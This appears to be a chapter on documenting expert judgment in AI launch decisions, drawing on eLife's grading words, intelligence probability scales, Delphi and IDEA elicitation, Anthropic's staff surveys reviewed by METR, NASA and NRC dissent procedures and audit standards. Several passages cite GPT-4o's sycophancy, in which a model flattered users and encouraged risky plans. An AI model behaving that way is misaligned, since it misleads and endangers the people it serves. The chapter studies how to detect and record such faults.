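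The framework does not specify how much benefit justifies how much harm, so two reviewers could agree on all the evidence and still disagree about the drug. But they could find out where they disagree. For example, one might doubt the evidence on liver damage, while the other accepts it and thinks the patients are ill enough to justify the risk.

The row for existing treatments would have been especially useful for GPT-4o. OpenAI's alternative to launching HH was to keep the current version, so it would have had to write down what users would gain from the change. It would have listed both the A/B results and the testers' remarks in the evidence column, and it would have had to explain in the next column why the A/B results outweighed the remarks.

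### Eleven words in place of a verdict

The FDA fixes the headings but lets reviewers choose their words, while the biology journal eLife also fixes the words. In 2023, eLife stopped accepting or rejecting papers after peer review. Its editors still select which submissions to send to reviewers (about 35% in 2025), but eLife publishes every paper sent for review, along with the reviews and a short assessment. The editor and reviewers write the assessment together, using a fixed vocabulary to describe the significance of the findings and the strength of the evidence. The table gives shortened versions of eLife's definitions and the median rating readers gave each word in Hardwicke and colleagues' experiment.

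| Word | Meaning | Readers' median rating (0–100) |
|---|---|---|
| **Significance** | | |
| Landmark | Profound implications and, probably, widespread influence | 94 |
| Fundamental | Substantial progress on a major research question | 83 |
| Important | Implications beyond one subfield | 72 |
| Valuable | Implications for one subfield | 70 |
| Useful | Narrow importance and scope | 60 |
| **Strength of evidence** | | |
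| Exceptional | Sets a new standard for the field | 95 |
| Compelling | More rigorous than the state of the art | 80 |
| Convincing | Sound methods, in line with the state of the art | 75 |
| Solid | Broadly supports the claims, with minor weaknesses | 74 |
| Incomplete | Only partly supports the main claims | 20 |
| Inadequate | Does not support the main claims | 10 |

The participants, nearly all of whom had doctorates, read one-line descriptions of imaginary studies and moved a slider to show how significant or well supported each one sounded. Hardwicke and colleagues then checked whether each person's ratings put the words in eLife's order. Only 20% got the order right for significance and 15% for strength of evidence. Almost as many people rated "solid" above "convincing" as ranked all six evidence words correctly. When the researchers tested a plainer scale they had written themselves,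 running from "very weak support" to "very strong support", 67% of people ranked its words correctly for evidence and 62% for importance.

Most of the mistakes were small, and real readers see a whole paragraph instead of a single word. The gap between "solid", at 74, and "incomplete", at 20, seems more serious to me than the confusion among the highest terms. A reviewer who thinks a paper is middling has no word for it and must choose between praising it and criticizing it. Hardwicke and colleagues suggest printing the full scale beside each assessment with the chosen word highlighted, which would at least show readers how the words are ordered.

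The grades seem to give authors a reason to improve their papers. In *The eLife Model*, Adamson, who works for eLife, compared the first and final versions of 2,051 papers. The evidence grade rose for 44% and fell for 2%. More than three-quarters of the papers first graded "incomplete" or "inadequate" improved. These figures probably overstate the improvement a little, because Adamson had to leave out 516 papers without a final version, and some of their authors may have been unable to fix the problems. Editors and reviewers also regraded papers that had been revised at their request, so they were probably inclined to view the changes favorably.

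Other organisations soon turned eLife's verbal ratings back into pass-or-fail verdicts. Clarivate, which runs the Web of Science database, gives full coverage only to journals that reject papers which fail peer review. Retraction Watch's *eLife won't get an impact factor, says Clarivate* (2024) reported that Clarivate would keep indexing eLife's papers only if the journal left out those it rated "incomplete" or "inadequate". eLife agreed to send only papers rated "solid" or better, about 93% of the total. This put the cutoff between "incomplete" and "solid", where the scale has no intermediate term. eLife also lost its impact factor, a measure of how often researchers cite a journal's papers.

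The Scholarly Kitchen's *Disruption as an end in itself* (2024) defended Clarivate's rule as a longstanding policy that eLife's practice plainly broke. cOAlition S, a group of research funders, objected that Clarivate was punishing a journal for openly labelling weak papers while rewarding journals that publish weak papers without labels. I find cOAlition S's argument stronger, since a reader learns more from the label "incomplete" than from the fact that a journal accepted the paper. But many universities still judge researchers by impact factors. According to Rodgers and Pattinson, two of eLife's senior staff, submissions fell from 6,396 in 2024 to 2,853 in 2025, falling 18% in the UK and 80% in China.

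eLife also counts the words itself. In eLife's *Scientific Publishing*, a 2026 editorial, its editors argue that the quality of its papers has held up because reviewers use each term about as often as before. That is some reassurance, but reviewers who grade papers against the others they have seen lately would produce the same pattern even if the general standard had slipped.

### What "unlikely" means

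Words for probability cause even more trouble than words for quality, because people think they agree on what they mean. In March 1951 US intelligence officials wrote that a Soviet-backed attack on Yugoslavia that year was "a serious possibility". A few days later a State Department official asked Sherman Kent, one of the officials responsible, what odds they had in mind. In *Words of Estimative Probability*, Kent recalled answering about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack, which startled the official, who had assumed much lower odds. Kent then asked his colleagues on the board that had approved the sentence what odds they had meant, and their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

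Kent and a colleague tried to standardize the vocabulary for probability. They began with eleven phrases, but soon decided that the evidence could not support such fine distinctions and that readers would miss them. They settled on five, from "almost certainly not" (about 7%) to "almost certain" (about 93%). Some colleagues, whom Kent called the poets, thought this gave language a bogus precision. They also pointed out that many readers were poets too, and would miss the exact meaning however carefully an analyst chose the word, which Kent admitted was true and said he deplored.

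*The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions*, by Wark, reports a survey of 240 intelligence analysts and 63 policy officials about the odds they attached to words like "probably". Wark counted a consensus when at least 70% of people gave a figure within ten points of the most common answer. Among analysts, 90% did so for "probably" and 80% for "unlikely", but only 53% for "possibly" and 49% for "serious possibility". Policy officials also tended to read lower odds into the words than analysts did, so a warning could seem weaker to the people who had to act on it than the analysts intended.

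The US intelligence agencies now have an official scale. The ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), a directive from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence that analysts know as ICD 203, sets out seven bands:

- almost no chance: 1–5%
- very unlikely: 5–20%
- unlikely: 20–45%
- roughly even chance: 45–55%
- likely: 55–80%
- very likely: 80–95%
- almost certain: 95–99%

Analysts must also keep likelihood separate from confidence, which describes how good the evidence is, and must not put both in the same sentence. Two testers may both think an AI model is unlikely to help with a cyberattack, one after a month of failed attempts to make it do so and the other after an afternoon. They may give the same likelihood, but only the first should have much confidence in it.

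An official scale for probability words does not help much if readers don't look at it. Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019), in *Verbal probabilities*, showed 924 people sentences from US intelligence reports and asked what range of probabilities the writers meant. They scored each answer by its overlap with the official band. If someone took "very unlikely" to mean 1–15%, for instance, and the official band was 5–20%, the two ranges overlapped by 10 points and together covered 19, for a score of 53%. People who saw only the words averaged 32%. A link to the full table, or a box that appeared when they moved the mouse over the word, did not help substantially. Printing the range in brackets after the word raised the average to 66%.

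So the poets were right that readers will not study a glossary, but numbers can still get the meaning across, as Kent argued. Printing percentages beside the standard words was the only format in the experiment that worked well, yet ICD 203 requires the words but not the percentages. A former analyst writes in The Cipher Brief's *Intelligence Reform Should Include an Updated Probability Yardstick* that only a tiny share of the thousands of assessments he worked on used the framework, and he proposes cutting its seven bands to four.

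Medicine has the same problem, with higher stakes for the reader. In European drug leaflets, a "rare" side effect affects fewer than 1 in 1,000 people. According to *Imprecision and Preferences in Interpretation of Verbal Probabilities in Health*, people on average take "rare" to mean 10%, at least a hundred times too high.

### When to put a number beside the word

A numerical range helps when a term like "very unlikely" refers to an event that will clearly either happen or not. If a tester writes "It is very unlikely (5–20%) that users will get past this safeguard within a month of launch", a manager knows what the tester means, and a month later anyone can see whether it happened. After a few dozen such forecasts, the company can check whether events its testers called very unlikely happened between 5% and 20% of the time.

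A number range gives false precision when there is nothing to count. If a tester writes that a model's character is "good (80%)", no later event could show that 60% would have been more accurate. Hardwicke and colleagues also suggest number ranges for eLife's words, though they share the worry that the numbers may make a vague opinion look objective. They argue that the ranges would help reviewers and readers use the words in the same way. That seems reasonable as long as nobody averages the results, but a plain description of each level would serve the same purpose and be less tempting to average.

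Numbers also affect the people who give them differently from the people who read them. *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision* (Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser, 2017) reports survey experiments with national security professionals. Those who read probabilities as numbers were less willing to support risky actions and more open to gathering further information, the opposite of what critics of numbers had feared. But when the professionals estimated probabilities themselves, using numbers made them more overconfident, especially the weaker forecasters. A developer should therefore give its managers ranges and tell its testers how their earlier estimates turned out.

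The scale also has to suit the risk. ICD 203 has no term for probabilities below 1%, which is fine for forecasting elections but not for assessing catastrophic risks. The shuttle engineers' estimate of a 1 in 100 chance of disaster would count as "almost no chance", and the managers' estimate of 1 in 100,000 would have no term at all. Anyone who describes the risk of an AI catastrophe as "low" should at least say whether they mean one in a hundred or one in a million. If they can't, they should write that down, because readers would otherwise supply their own number.

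### From "it feels off" to a question

Suppose one of OpenAI's testers had written in April 2025 that the new version felt slightly off, and a colleague had asked her which conversations bothered her. In this hypothetical example, she picks out four in which a user describes a risky plan and the model encourages it. Together they write a question: when a user describes a plan that could seriously harm them, does the new version encourage it more than the version now in use?

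The current version, the obvious comparison, may have the same fault, as GG did, and the fault can grow a little with each update. So they also compare against an older version that the testers trusted, and they plan to keep using it in later launches.

They then write a hundred new opening messages and use each one to start a conversation with each of the three versions. Experienced readers will review the conversations without knowing which version produced them. Before anyone starts reading, the tester and her colleague agree on the possible answers and what will follow from each, and write this down. They date the page and send a copy to someone outside the team.

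| Answer | What the readers found | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| No worse | The new version challenges harmful plans at least as clearly as both older versions. | This concern no longer stands in the way of a launch. |
| Worse in tone | It flatters users more, but still warns them about the danger. | The head of the launch may go ahead, but must first write down why the benefits justify it. |
| Worse in substance | It encourages a harmful plan that either older version challenged, and does so again in at least three of ten reruns. | The launch waits for a fix and a new set of conversations. |
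| Cannot tell | The readers disagree, or the conversations are too short to show the problem. | The team runs longer conversations. Nobody may report this answer as a pass. |

The limit of three reruns out of ten is arbitrary, and four would have been just as defensible. Setting it in advance is useful because a manager who sees a result of three cannot then claim that the limit was always four. Readers still have to judge whether a reply encourages a plan or merely sympathises with the user, because that cannot be determined by counting.

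The question may also miss what the tester noticed. Perhaps she was bothered by the way the model kept conversations going, and only happened to see it when the model was discussing risky plans. She should therefore read the question before the test begins and say whether it captures her worry. If the answer is "no worse" but the model still feels off to her, the team should record that too and ask her for more conversations.

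## Collecting judgments and preserving disagreement

The tester and her colleague now have a question, four possible answers and a hundred conversations with each version of the model. They still need people to read the conversations, and how they collect the readers' answers can change the result. If the readers answer as a group and the most senior one speaks first, the others may defer to him, and the record will then show one opinion several times. The team can avoid most of this by having each reader write down an answer before any discussion, and by keeping that answer on file even if the reader later changes their mind.

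### Choosing judges and recording what they saw

Reputation is a poor basis for choosing judges. In *Expert Status and Performance* (2011), Mark Burgman and his colleagues asked experts to predict how well they and their peers would do on sets of questions. The experts largely agreed about who would do best, but their rankings were a poor guide to actual performance.

A developer should choose judges who have practice at the particular task. To judge sycophancy, for example, it might choose people who have held long conversations with several earlier models. It should include some who did not help train the new model, since the trainers have a stake in the answer.

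The record should also state which version of the model each judge used, with which tools and safeguards, for how many hours and on what kind of work, and whether she had already seen the test scores. Companies often try out several versions in the weeks before a launch, so a judge may have used an earlier version than the one released to the public.

### Answering alone, then arguing

Groups estimate well when members make independent errors, because many of the errors cancel out. Contact between members can reduce that independence. In *How Social Influence Can Undermine the Wisdom of Crowd Effect* (2011), Lorenz and colleagues asked 144 students in Zurich factual questions over five rounds. Students who could see one another's estimates moved closer together and grew more confident, but the group did not become more accurate.

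Yet discussion can help a great deal. In *Aggregated Knowledge from a Small Number of Debates Outperforms the Wisdom of Large Crowds*, Navajas and colleagues (2018) had more than 5,000 people at an event in Buenos Aires answer questions alone and then agree on answers in groups of five. The average of just four groups' answers was more accurate than the average of everyone's initial answers. The groups in Buenos Aires could exchange arguments, while the students in Zurich saw only numbers, which may explain much of the difference.

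The Delphi method lets experts exchange reasons without meeting. Researchers at RAND, a US research organisation, developed it in the 1950s. *An Experimental Application of the Delphi Method to the Use of Experts* (Dalkey and Helmer, 1963) describes an early trial in which seven experts estimated how many atomic bombs a Soviet planner would need to cut US arms production by a given amount. The experts filled in five questionnaires, and between rounds the researchers passed on facts and considerations that other experts had raised, without naming anyone. The first estimates ran from 50 bombs to 5,000, and the last from 167 to 360.

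Nobody could check whether the narrower range was also more accurate. Other studies have used questions with known answers, and Rowe and Wright (2001) tallied their results in *Expert Opinions in Forecasting*. Delphi groups were more accurate than a simple average of independent answers in twelve studies, less accurate in two and tied in two. They were more accurate than ordinary discussion groups in five studies, less accurate in one and tied in two. Many of the participants were students answering general-knowledge questions, so the results may not carry over to specialists.

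Woudenberg was harsher in *An Evaluation of Delphi* (1991), and attributed the agreement to pressure to conform. Anonymity does not remove that pressure, because a panellist who sees the group's median knows that her answer differs from it. Rowe and Wright had evidence for a partial remedy. People who received the others' reasons changed their answers less often than people who received only figures, but their changes tended to be improvements.

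Burgman's group developed the IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate), which keeps Delphi's private answers but adds open discussion and does not require the judges to agree. Each judge first studies the question alone and gives four figures: the lowest plausible value, the highest, her best guess, and how confident she is that the truth lies within her range. A facilitator shows everyone the answers under code names and leads a discussion of why they differ. Each judge then answers again in private, and the facilitator combines the second answers, usually by averaging them.

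Before comparing the ranges, the facilitator has to put them on the same footing. Suppose the question is how many of a hundred replies an experienced reader would call flattering. One judge guesses 12, with a range of 5 to 26, and is 70% confident in it. To convert this to a 90% range, the facilitator multiplies the distance from her best guess to each end by 90/70:

- Lower end: 12 − (7 × 90/70) = 3
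- Upper end: 12 + (14 × 90/70) = 30

This assumes her range would widen in proportion to her confidence, which may not be true, so the file should also keep her original figures.

Hemming and colleagues (2018) tested the protocol in *Eliciting Improved Quantitative Judgements Using the IDEA Protocol*. They put 76 people into eight groups and asked them about 14 future events on the Great Barrier Reef. The groups' pooled answers almost always beat those of individuals. The second round improved on the first, partly because people discovered that they had read the questions differently.

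If five judges expect 4 flattering replies in 100 and the sixth expects all 100 to be flattering, their average of 20 hides the disagreement. The sixth judge may have misread the question, or she may be the only one who tried the model in Hindi. Somebody has to ask her, and readers of the result should see that she disagreed.

All this evidence concerns questions with a right answer. Whether a model's flattery is bad enough to delay a launch doesn't have one, and nobody has shown that averaging judges' answers to such a question improves the result. The procedure is still worth copying for the record it leaves. Each judge writes an answer with her reasons, joins the discussion, then writes a second answer and explains any change. Seeing a conversation about medication that she had missed is a good reason to change, but if she changed because everyone else seemed sure, the group may have lost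 a useful dissenter.

### Sixteen answers about Claude Opus 4.6

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, its safety policy required extra safeguards for any model that could fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at the company. The model had saturated most of the automated tests for this ability, so Anthropic based its decision mainly on a survey of 16 technical staff, according to its *System Card* (2026) for the model.

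Earlier surveys had concentrated on the heaviest users. This time Anthropic included people from general research channels and from infrastructure and maintenance roles, because heavy users may have jobs that are unusually easy to automate. But it acknowledged that people need substantial experience with a model to have an informed opinion of it.

The main question was whether better tools and scaffolding (the software that organises a model's work) could make Opus 4.6 a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months. Eleven people thought this unlikely, three thought it likely, and two thought the model could already do it. Some of the five who gave the last two answers had also given answers that seemed to conflict with them, for example that the model probably could not handle week-long tasks even with human help. Anthropic contacted all five and reports that each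 either had an easier or different threshold in mind or became more pessimistic on reflection. It summarised the survey as 0 of 16 believing that the model could replace such a researcher.

Anthropic printed the first answers in the system card, where a close reader could find them, but left them out of its *Risk Report* (2026), a wider assessment of catastrophic risks from its models. Readers of the report learned only that "none of the participants believed" Opus 4.6 met the threshold.

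METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, examined the survey in its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026). Anthropic had told METR that one of the five never directly answered the question, even after the follow-up, and "was clearly answering something different". Anthropic may well have understood this person correctly, but it had counted a missing answer as a "no", which METR considered a significant fault.

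METR also objected to the answer options. The lowest was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so a respondent who put the chance at 45% had to tick the same box as one who put it at 0.1%. Even if all sixteen respondents had ticked it, the survey could not have shown that they thought replacement was very unlikely. METR proposed adding an option for less than 1%, or letting people write any percentage.

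The wording may also have influenced people's answers. Anthropic named the survey "Opus 4.6 ASL 4 AI R&D Survey", after the stricter safety level at stake, and told staff at the top of the form that it was a main input for ruling that level in or out. The crucial question was in a table about capabilities "that we don't expect to see in the next 3 months", so an employee who did expect to see them had to contradict the heading.

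METR worried that employees might feel more pressure to give reassuring answers in a follow-up conversation than on a form. It had no reason to think that Anthropic had pressed anyone hard, though it had seen only summaries of the conversations, and it rated the problem as minor. The choice of whom to contact seems at least as important as the tone. Anthropic had good reason to question people whose answers conflicted. However, it questioned only those who had given alarming answers, so the follow-up could lower the count of alarming answers but not raise it. Some of the other eleven may also have misread the threshold, perhaps by imagining a harder one. Anthropic could have contacted all sixteen, or everyone whose answers conflicted in either direction.

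METR thought sixteen people was a small sample, and asked Anthropic to describe in future what access participants had and for how long. The risk report disclosed only that some of their experience was with earlier versions of the model. METR's own earlier experiments also made it doubt that staff can judge such things accurately. In one, published in 2025, experienced programmers believed AI tools had made them about 20% faster when they had taken 19% longer. The tools have improved a lot since, but the experiment is still a reason to distrust people's impressions of how much a model helps them.

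An accurate summary would have shown both sets of answers:

| Could Opus 4.6 replace an entry-level researcher? | First answer | After Anthropic contacted five people |
|---|---|---|
| Already possible | 2 | 0 |
| Likely within three months | 3 | 0 |
| Unlikely within three months (under 50%) | 11 | 15 |
| No direct answer | 0 | 1 |

The right-hand column matches METR's suggested correction. A sentence below the table should say that Anthropic did not question the other eleven in the same way, and that the lowest available answer was "under 50%". Publishing the five people's own explanations anonymously would be better still, because readers could then judge whether "more pessimistic upon reflection" described a change of mind or a concession.

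METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of Opus 4.6 causing a catastrophe by automating research was very low. But it relied on outside evidence, including its own tests and several months of public use in which nobody had credibly reported such automation. METR would probably have disagreed based on Anthropic's evidence alone.

### Eighteen answers about Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026 Anthropic surveyed 18 people about Claude Mythos Preview, a more capable model that it offered only to selected partners. The model's *System Card* (2026) reports that one respondent thought it could already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer, and four gave it a 50% chance of doing so after three months' work on scaffolding. Anthropic wrote that "we suspect those numbers would go down with a clarifying dialogue", but this time it did not hold one.

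This record is better in one respect, because the first answers stand as the result. But Anthropic encouraged readers to discount those answers, and it did not ask the five people anything first. If it thought the five had misunderstood, a short written question to all 18 would have settled whether they had.

The first answers showed no rise in concern, going from 5 of 16 to 5 of 18. Comparing the two headline results is therefore also misleading, because going from 0 of 16 to 5 of 18 looks like a sharp rise. The lack of a rise in the first answers is odd, because the new model was much stronger. Staff may have raised their idea of what an entry-level researcher does, or the two groups may have differed. An outsider cannot tell, because the system card does not describe the 18 or how long they had used the model.

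The survey mattered less this time. Anthropic had rewritten its policy, and the threshold now concerned whether a model could replace its whole research staff or dramatically speed up AI progress. The company based its decision mainly on the qualitative judgment of its Responsible Scaling Officer, the executive who oversees the policy. Anthropic admitted it was "inherently difficult to make its basis legible", and published examples of the model's mistakes to help readers understand the judgment.

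In its June assessment of Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic reported no staff survey on this question. Instead, it described mistakes from a sample of 886 everyday uses, alongside a trend in test scores and internal measures that it mostly kept private. The examples are vivid and help readers see why the company reached its view, but unlike a survey, they can't show whether anyone there disagreed.

### NASA's formal dissent

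A survey picks up disagreement before a decision, but someone who still disagrees afterwards needs a person who is obliged to answer her, as the losses of the space shuttles Challenger and Columbia showed. In January 2003, a piece of foam struck Columbia's wing during launch. Engineers tried three times to get pictures of the damage from outside the shuttle, but managers did not pursue the requests. One engineer, Rodney Rocha, wrote an email warning of grave hazards but never sent it to the managers. Columbia broke up on its return, killing all seven people on board. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that the engineers had faced the same reversed burden of proof as Boisjoly before the Challenger launch.

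NASA's rules for managing space flight projects now let each team member agree with a decision, disagree but support it, or disagree and file a formal dissent. Formal dissents should be kept for matters important enough to need a higher manager's attention. The dissenter and the decision-maker write a joint document setting out the facts they agree on, their two positions with reasons, and what each recommends. The document goes to the next level of management, and the level above that is also notified. The manager who decides must do so in writing and reply to the dissenter, who can appeal as far as NASA's Administrator.

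The joint document is the best-designed part of the procedure. Boisjoly's managers could dismiss his concern as unquantified, but a manager who has to co-sign an account of a concern must first understand it. The reply goes into the project's records, but NASA has no general duty to publish it.

The public did hear about one disagreement among NASA's leaders. In June 2006, the chief engineer, Christopher Scolese, and the chief safety officer, Bryan O'Connor, declined to endorse the next launch of the shuttle Discovery because foam might again come loose. The Administrator, Michael Griffin, overruled them. Scolese and O'Connor did not press their objections further because the crew could shelter in the space station if the shuttle was damaged. Discovery flew safely, but that doesn't show they were wrong about the risk.

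Scolese and O'Connor were senior officials whose job was to object. It is much harder to know whether a junior engineer would object, because NASA does not appear to publish regular counts of formal dissents or of what later happens to the people who file them. In 2004, consultants NASA had hired to assess its culture reported that staff did not feel fully comfortable raising safety concerns with management. The present procedure did not yet exist, so this finding shows why NASA needed one but not whether it works.

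### Differing professional opinions at the nuclear regulator

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) brings in people other than the dissenter's managers to review disagreements. An employee who disagrees with an established agency position can file a differing professional opinion. A senior manager then appoints a small panel to examine it, normally including someone from a list the employee proposes. The panel reports to that manager, who must give the employee a written decision. The employee can appeal, usually to the agency's top career official. After the case closes, the employee can ask the NRC to publish the file, and the agency does so after removing sensitive information.

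Michael Peck, formerly the NRC's senior inspector at the Diablo Canyon nuclear plant in California, used this route in 2013. New research suggested that nearby faults could shake the plant harder than its licence allowed for. Peck argued that the plant should shut down until its owner had shown that the equipment could withstand such an earthquake. The panel disagreed, and in 2014 the NRC rejected his appeal. By then the Associated Press had obtained and reported his opinion. The NRC later published the file, so outsiders can read Peck's argument beside the replies and see that the agency addressed it, even if they disagree with the outcome.

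Employees file only a few of these opinions each year, which could mean that they rarely disagree strongly or that they are afraid to say so. The NRC looked into the second possibility in a 2018 internal report, *Study of Reprisal and Chilling Effect for Raising Mission-Related Concerns and Differing Views*. Some employees who had used the agency's routes for dissent believed that doing so had harmed their careers, and others said they kept quiet for fear of such harm. Their accounts don't prove that managers retaliated, but the belief that managers retaliate is enough to keep employees from using a procedure.

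### The reviews behind aducanumab

An FDA scientist who reviews a new drug writes down her own conclusion as part of her job, so she does not have to start a special procedure to disagree. A 2007 law requires the agency to publish its reviews when it approves a drug, including a summary that notes important disagreements within the review team and how the agency resolved them. Once a scientific review is final, neither managers nor the reviewer may alter it.

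In March 2019 Biogen stopped two large trials of aducanumab, its drug for Alzheimer's disease, because they seemed bound to fail. When it later analysed the full data, it found that patients on the high dose in one trial had declined 22% more slowly than those on a placebo, but that the drug had not helped in the other trial. Billy Dunn, who headed the FDA's neuroscience office, thought the successful trial was persuasive. Tristan Massie, the agency's statistical reviewer, thought the evidence did not show that the drug worked. In November 2020 the FDA asked its outside advisers whether the successful trial, viewed on its own, provided strong evidence of effectiveness. One said yes, eight said no and two were uncertain.

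In June 2021 the FDA approved the drug anyway, by a route called accelerated approval. The drug removed amyloid, a protein that builds up in patients' brains, and the agency judged that this was reasonably likely to predict a benefit. Nobody had asked the advisers about that route, and three of them resigned. Later that month the agency published its reviews. Readers could see that Massie had objected and that Sylva Collins, the head of the biostatistics office, had opposed any kind of approval, along with the reasons that more senior officials gave for going ahead.

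Publication did not change the FDA's decision, but it gave others grounds to question it. In 2022 Medicare, the US public insurer for older people, restricted coverage of the drug to patients in clinical trials. A congressional investigation reported later that year that the approval had been "rife with irregularities", including unusually close contact between the agency and Biogen. Biogen gave up the drug in 2024 without finishing the trial meant to confirm its benefit, so that trial will not show whether Massie was right. Two later drugs that remove amyloid slowed the disease modestly, which partly supports Dunn.

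The public record does not show that Massie or Collins suffered for their views. The wider evidence on retaliation is old and weak. In 2006 the Union of Concerned Scientists, a campaigning group, surveyed FDA scientists. Roughly two in five respondents said they could not voice public health concerns in public without fearing retaliation. But fewer than one in five of the scientists surveyed responded, and those with a grievance may have been more likely to reply.

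An AI developer could cheaply copy the FDA's rule about finished reviews. Each tester would sign a short report before the launch meeting, and nobody could edit it afterwards. Whoever approved the launch would have to answer any objection in writing, and the company would publish a summary of the objections and answers. If OpenAI had done this in April 2025, the concerns of the testers who found GPT-4o "slightly off" would have been on record even if they were overruled.

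## Writing a record that another expert can follow

Signed reports record what each tester thought, but an outsider also needs to know how the company got from those reports to its decision. ISA 230, the international standard on audit documentation, requires financial auditors to record this kind of reasoning well enough for "an experienced auditor, having no previous connection with the audit" to understand it. An AI developer could adopt this test almost unchanged.

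### What auditors have to write down

An auditor examines a company's accounts and gives an opinion on whether they are fair. Much of the work is judgment, for example about whether customers will pay their debts. IAASA's *International Standard on Auditing (Ireland) 230 Audit Documentation* (2022) requires the file to show an experienced auditor who is new to the audit what the auditors did and found, what significant matters came up, what they concluded, and the significant professional judgments behind those conclusions.

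Under the standard, this newcomer has practical audit experience and a reasonable understanding of the client's industry, so the auditor doesn't have to explain accounting. A spoken explanation from the auditor may clarify what is in the file, but it can't support a conclusion on its own. For an AI launch, the equivalent reader would be someone who has tested other language models but wasn't involved with this one.

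Several of the detailed rules would suit a launch decision:

- The file gives the names of the people who did and reviewed the work, with dates.
- It identifies what they tested precisely enough for someone else to find it. An auditor who sampled shipping reports might write that she took every 125th report, starting with number 12345.
- If the auditor found information that conflicts with her final conclusion on a significant matter, she writes down how she dealt with it.
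- Irish auditors must complete the file within 60 days of their report. After that they may not delete anything until the retention period ends, normally after at least five years, and they must log who made any later change, when and why.

The rule about conflicting information is the most useful of these, since it would have covered the testers' unease about GPT-4o.

ICAEW, a professional body for accountants, says in *Documentation of significant professional judgements* that auditors must document a judgment only where a reader needs the record to understand the audit properly. Documenting every judgment is neither necessary nor practicable, according to the auditing standard. But the more a conclusion depends on judgment, the more auditors should write.

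Developers should not copy the part of the standard that lets auditors throw away notes reflecting "incomplete or preliminary thinking". Throwing them away does little harm when the client's invoices and bank statements still exist. A tester's remark that a model feels slightly off is also preliminary thinking, but it may be the only trace of the problem, so a developer should keep it.

### When a correct figure misleads

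The UK's audit regulator, the Financial Reporting Council (FRC), reports that the most significant faults its inspectors found over several years involved poor judgment. Its *Professional Judgement Guidance* (2022) suggests that the auditor first consider who should make the judgment, then set out the objectives and alternatives, gather and analyse information, and stand back to look at the whole before concluding. She need not document each step, but a reader should be able to see the process, the evidence, the alternatives she considered, and whether her judgment fits everything else she learned.

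In one of the FRC's invented examples, a manufacturer reports year-end net debt (borrowings minus cash) of £8 million, although the figure was around £24 million for most of the year. Shortly before the year ended, the company temporarily raised its cash by delaying payments to suppliers and offering customers discounts for paying early. Its managers defend the £8 million by saying that they had normal commercial reasons for these steps, that the auditors have already checked the balances, and that an investor could work out what happened from other parts of the accounts.

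The audit partner answers each claim separately. She has some doubt about the commercial reasons, and she replies that a correct figure can still mislead. She accepts that an investor might in principle piece the story together, but thinks it would be very difficult. She then lists four options: leave the note as it is, delete the net debt figure, change it, or add an explanation. The FRC doesn't say which she should choose, because the example lacks the detail to decide.

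A launch record should handle favourable test results in the same way, by saying whether each one has any bearing on the testers' worry.

In another of the FRC's examples, a panel at an audit firm has to decide whether to keep a client whose managers may lack integrity. The panel collects information about the managers' honesty, the client's profitability and the firm's chances of winning other work, but never says what the decision is supposed to achieve. Without a stated objective, the panel has no agreed way to choose if the managers turn out to be dishonest and the client very profitable.

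### How qualitative researchers show their work

While auditors can usually trace a number to an invoice, researchers who interview people or observe them at work have to persuade readers of an interpretation. In *Naturalistic Inquiry* (1985), Yvonna Lincoln and Egon Guba proposed four criteria for judging such work, to replace the ones scientists apply to experiments. *Trustworthiness*, a summary from the University of Connecticut, pairs the old criteria with the new. The last column of this table applies them to a launch.

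| Criterion | Replaces | What it asks of a study | What it asks of a launch record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credibility | Internal validity | Do the findings ring true to the people in the study? | Does the tester recognise her own worry in the record's description of it? |
| Transferability | External validity | Could the findings apply in another setting? | Which languages, tasks and kinds of user did the testing cover? |
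| Dependability | Reliability | Would a repeat with similar people in a similar setting give the same findings? | Could another team follow the same steps? |
| Confirmability | Objectivity | Do the findings come from the evidence or from the researcher's bias? | Can a reader trace each conclusion to a transcript? |

Lincoln and Guba thought a researcher should describe the setting in enough detail for readers to judge a finding's transferability, because the researcher could not promise that it would hold elsewhere. A developer that tested its model only in English should say so, and leave readers in Brazil to decide how far the result applies there.

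Lincoln and Guba also proposed an inquiry audit, in which an auditor goes through the researcher's papers. The auditor examines how the researcher worked, to establish dependability, and whether the data support the conclusions, to establish confirmability. These are very close to a process check and a reasoning check. The papers themselves are the audit trail. In 1983 Edward Halpern divided them into six classes, which have fairly obvious counterparts in a launch:

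- **Raw data**, such as recordings and field notes. For a launch, these are the full conversations with the model.
- **Products of data reduction and analysis**, such as summaries, working hypotheses and hunches. These are the testers' notes, including the vague ones.
- **Products of reconstruction and synthesis**, such as themes and the final report. This is the launch record.
- **Process notes**, on methods and how they changed. These would show, for instance, that the testers switched to a newer version halfway through.
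- **Material on intentions and dispositions**, such as the proposal, personal notes and expectations.
- **Information on how the researcher developed the instruments**, such as pilot versions of a questionnaire. These are early drafts of the testers' instructions.

The fifth class includes reflexive notes, which auditors' files usually lack. In these notes, qualitative researchers record their own stake in the study, what they expect to find and how their expectations change. An open textbook from EdTech Books quotes Guba and Lincoln's warning that a study loses credibility if the researcher finds only what he or she expected at the start. A manager who wants to launch could write "I expect the testers to find nothing serious, and my team has promised this feature to a customer." She would still have a stake in the result, but readers would know which of her conclusions to examine most closely.

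Researchers also search for cases that contradict their finding, a practice called negative case analysis. Suppose a tester believes that a model gives in too easily when users argue with it. She would look for conversations in which it held firm. If it held firm about arithmetic but gave in about medicine, she would narrow her claim to medicine, which would make the problem easier to test for and fix. According to the textbook, researchers rarely do this extensively in a single study, but readers expect it in a series of studies by the same people on the same subject. A developer that launches several updates a year is in effect running such a series.

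There is less evidence for these methods than their popularity suggests. In *Critical Analysis of Strategies for Determining Rigor in Qualitative Inquiry* (2015), Morse observed that researchers were still using Lincoln and Guba's strategies decades later, although nobody had critically examined them. Morse also found it unclear whether Lincoln and Guba had meant every study to use every strategy. An audit trail may not make conclusions more accurate, but it is worth keeping here because it lets another person find mistakes.

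### What a checklist adds

Many health journals ask researchers who submit interview studies to complete COREQ, a 32-item checklist that Allison Tong, Peter Sainsbury and Jonathan Craig published in 2007. It covers who conducted the interviews, their relationship with the participants, how many people refused to take part, and how the researchers arrived at their themes.

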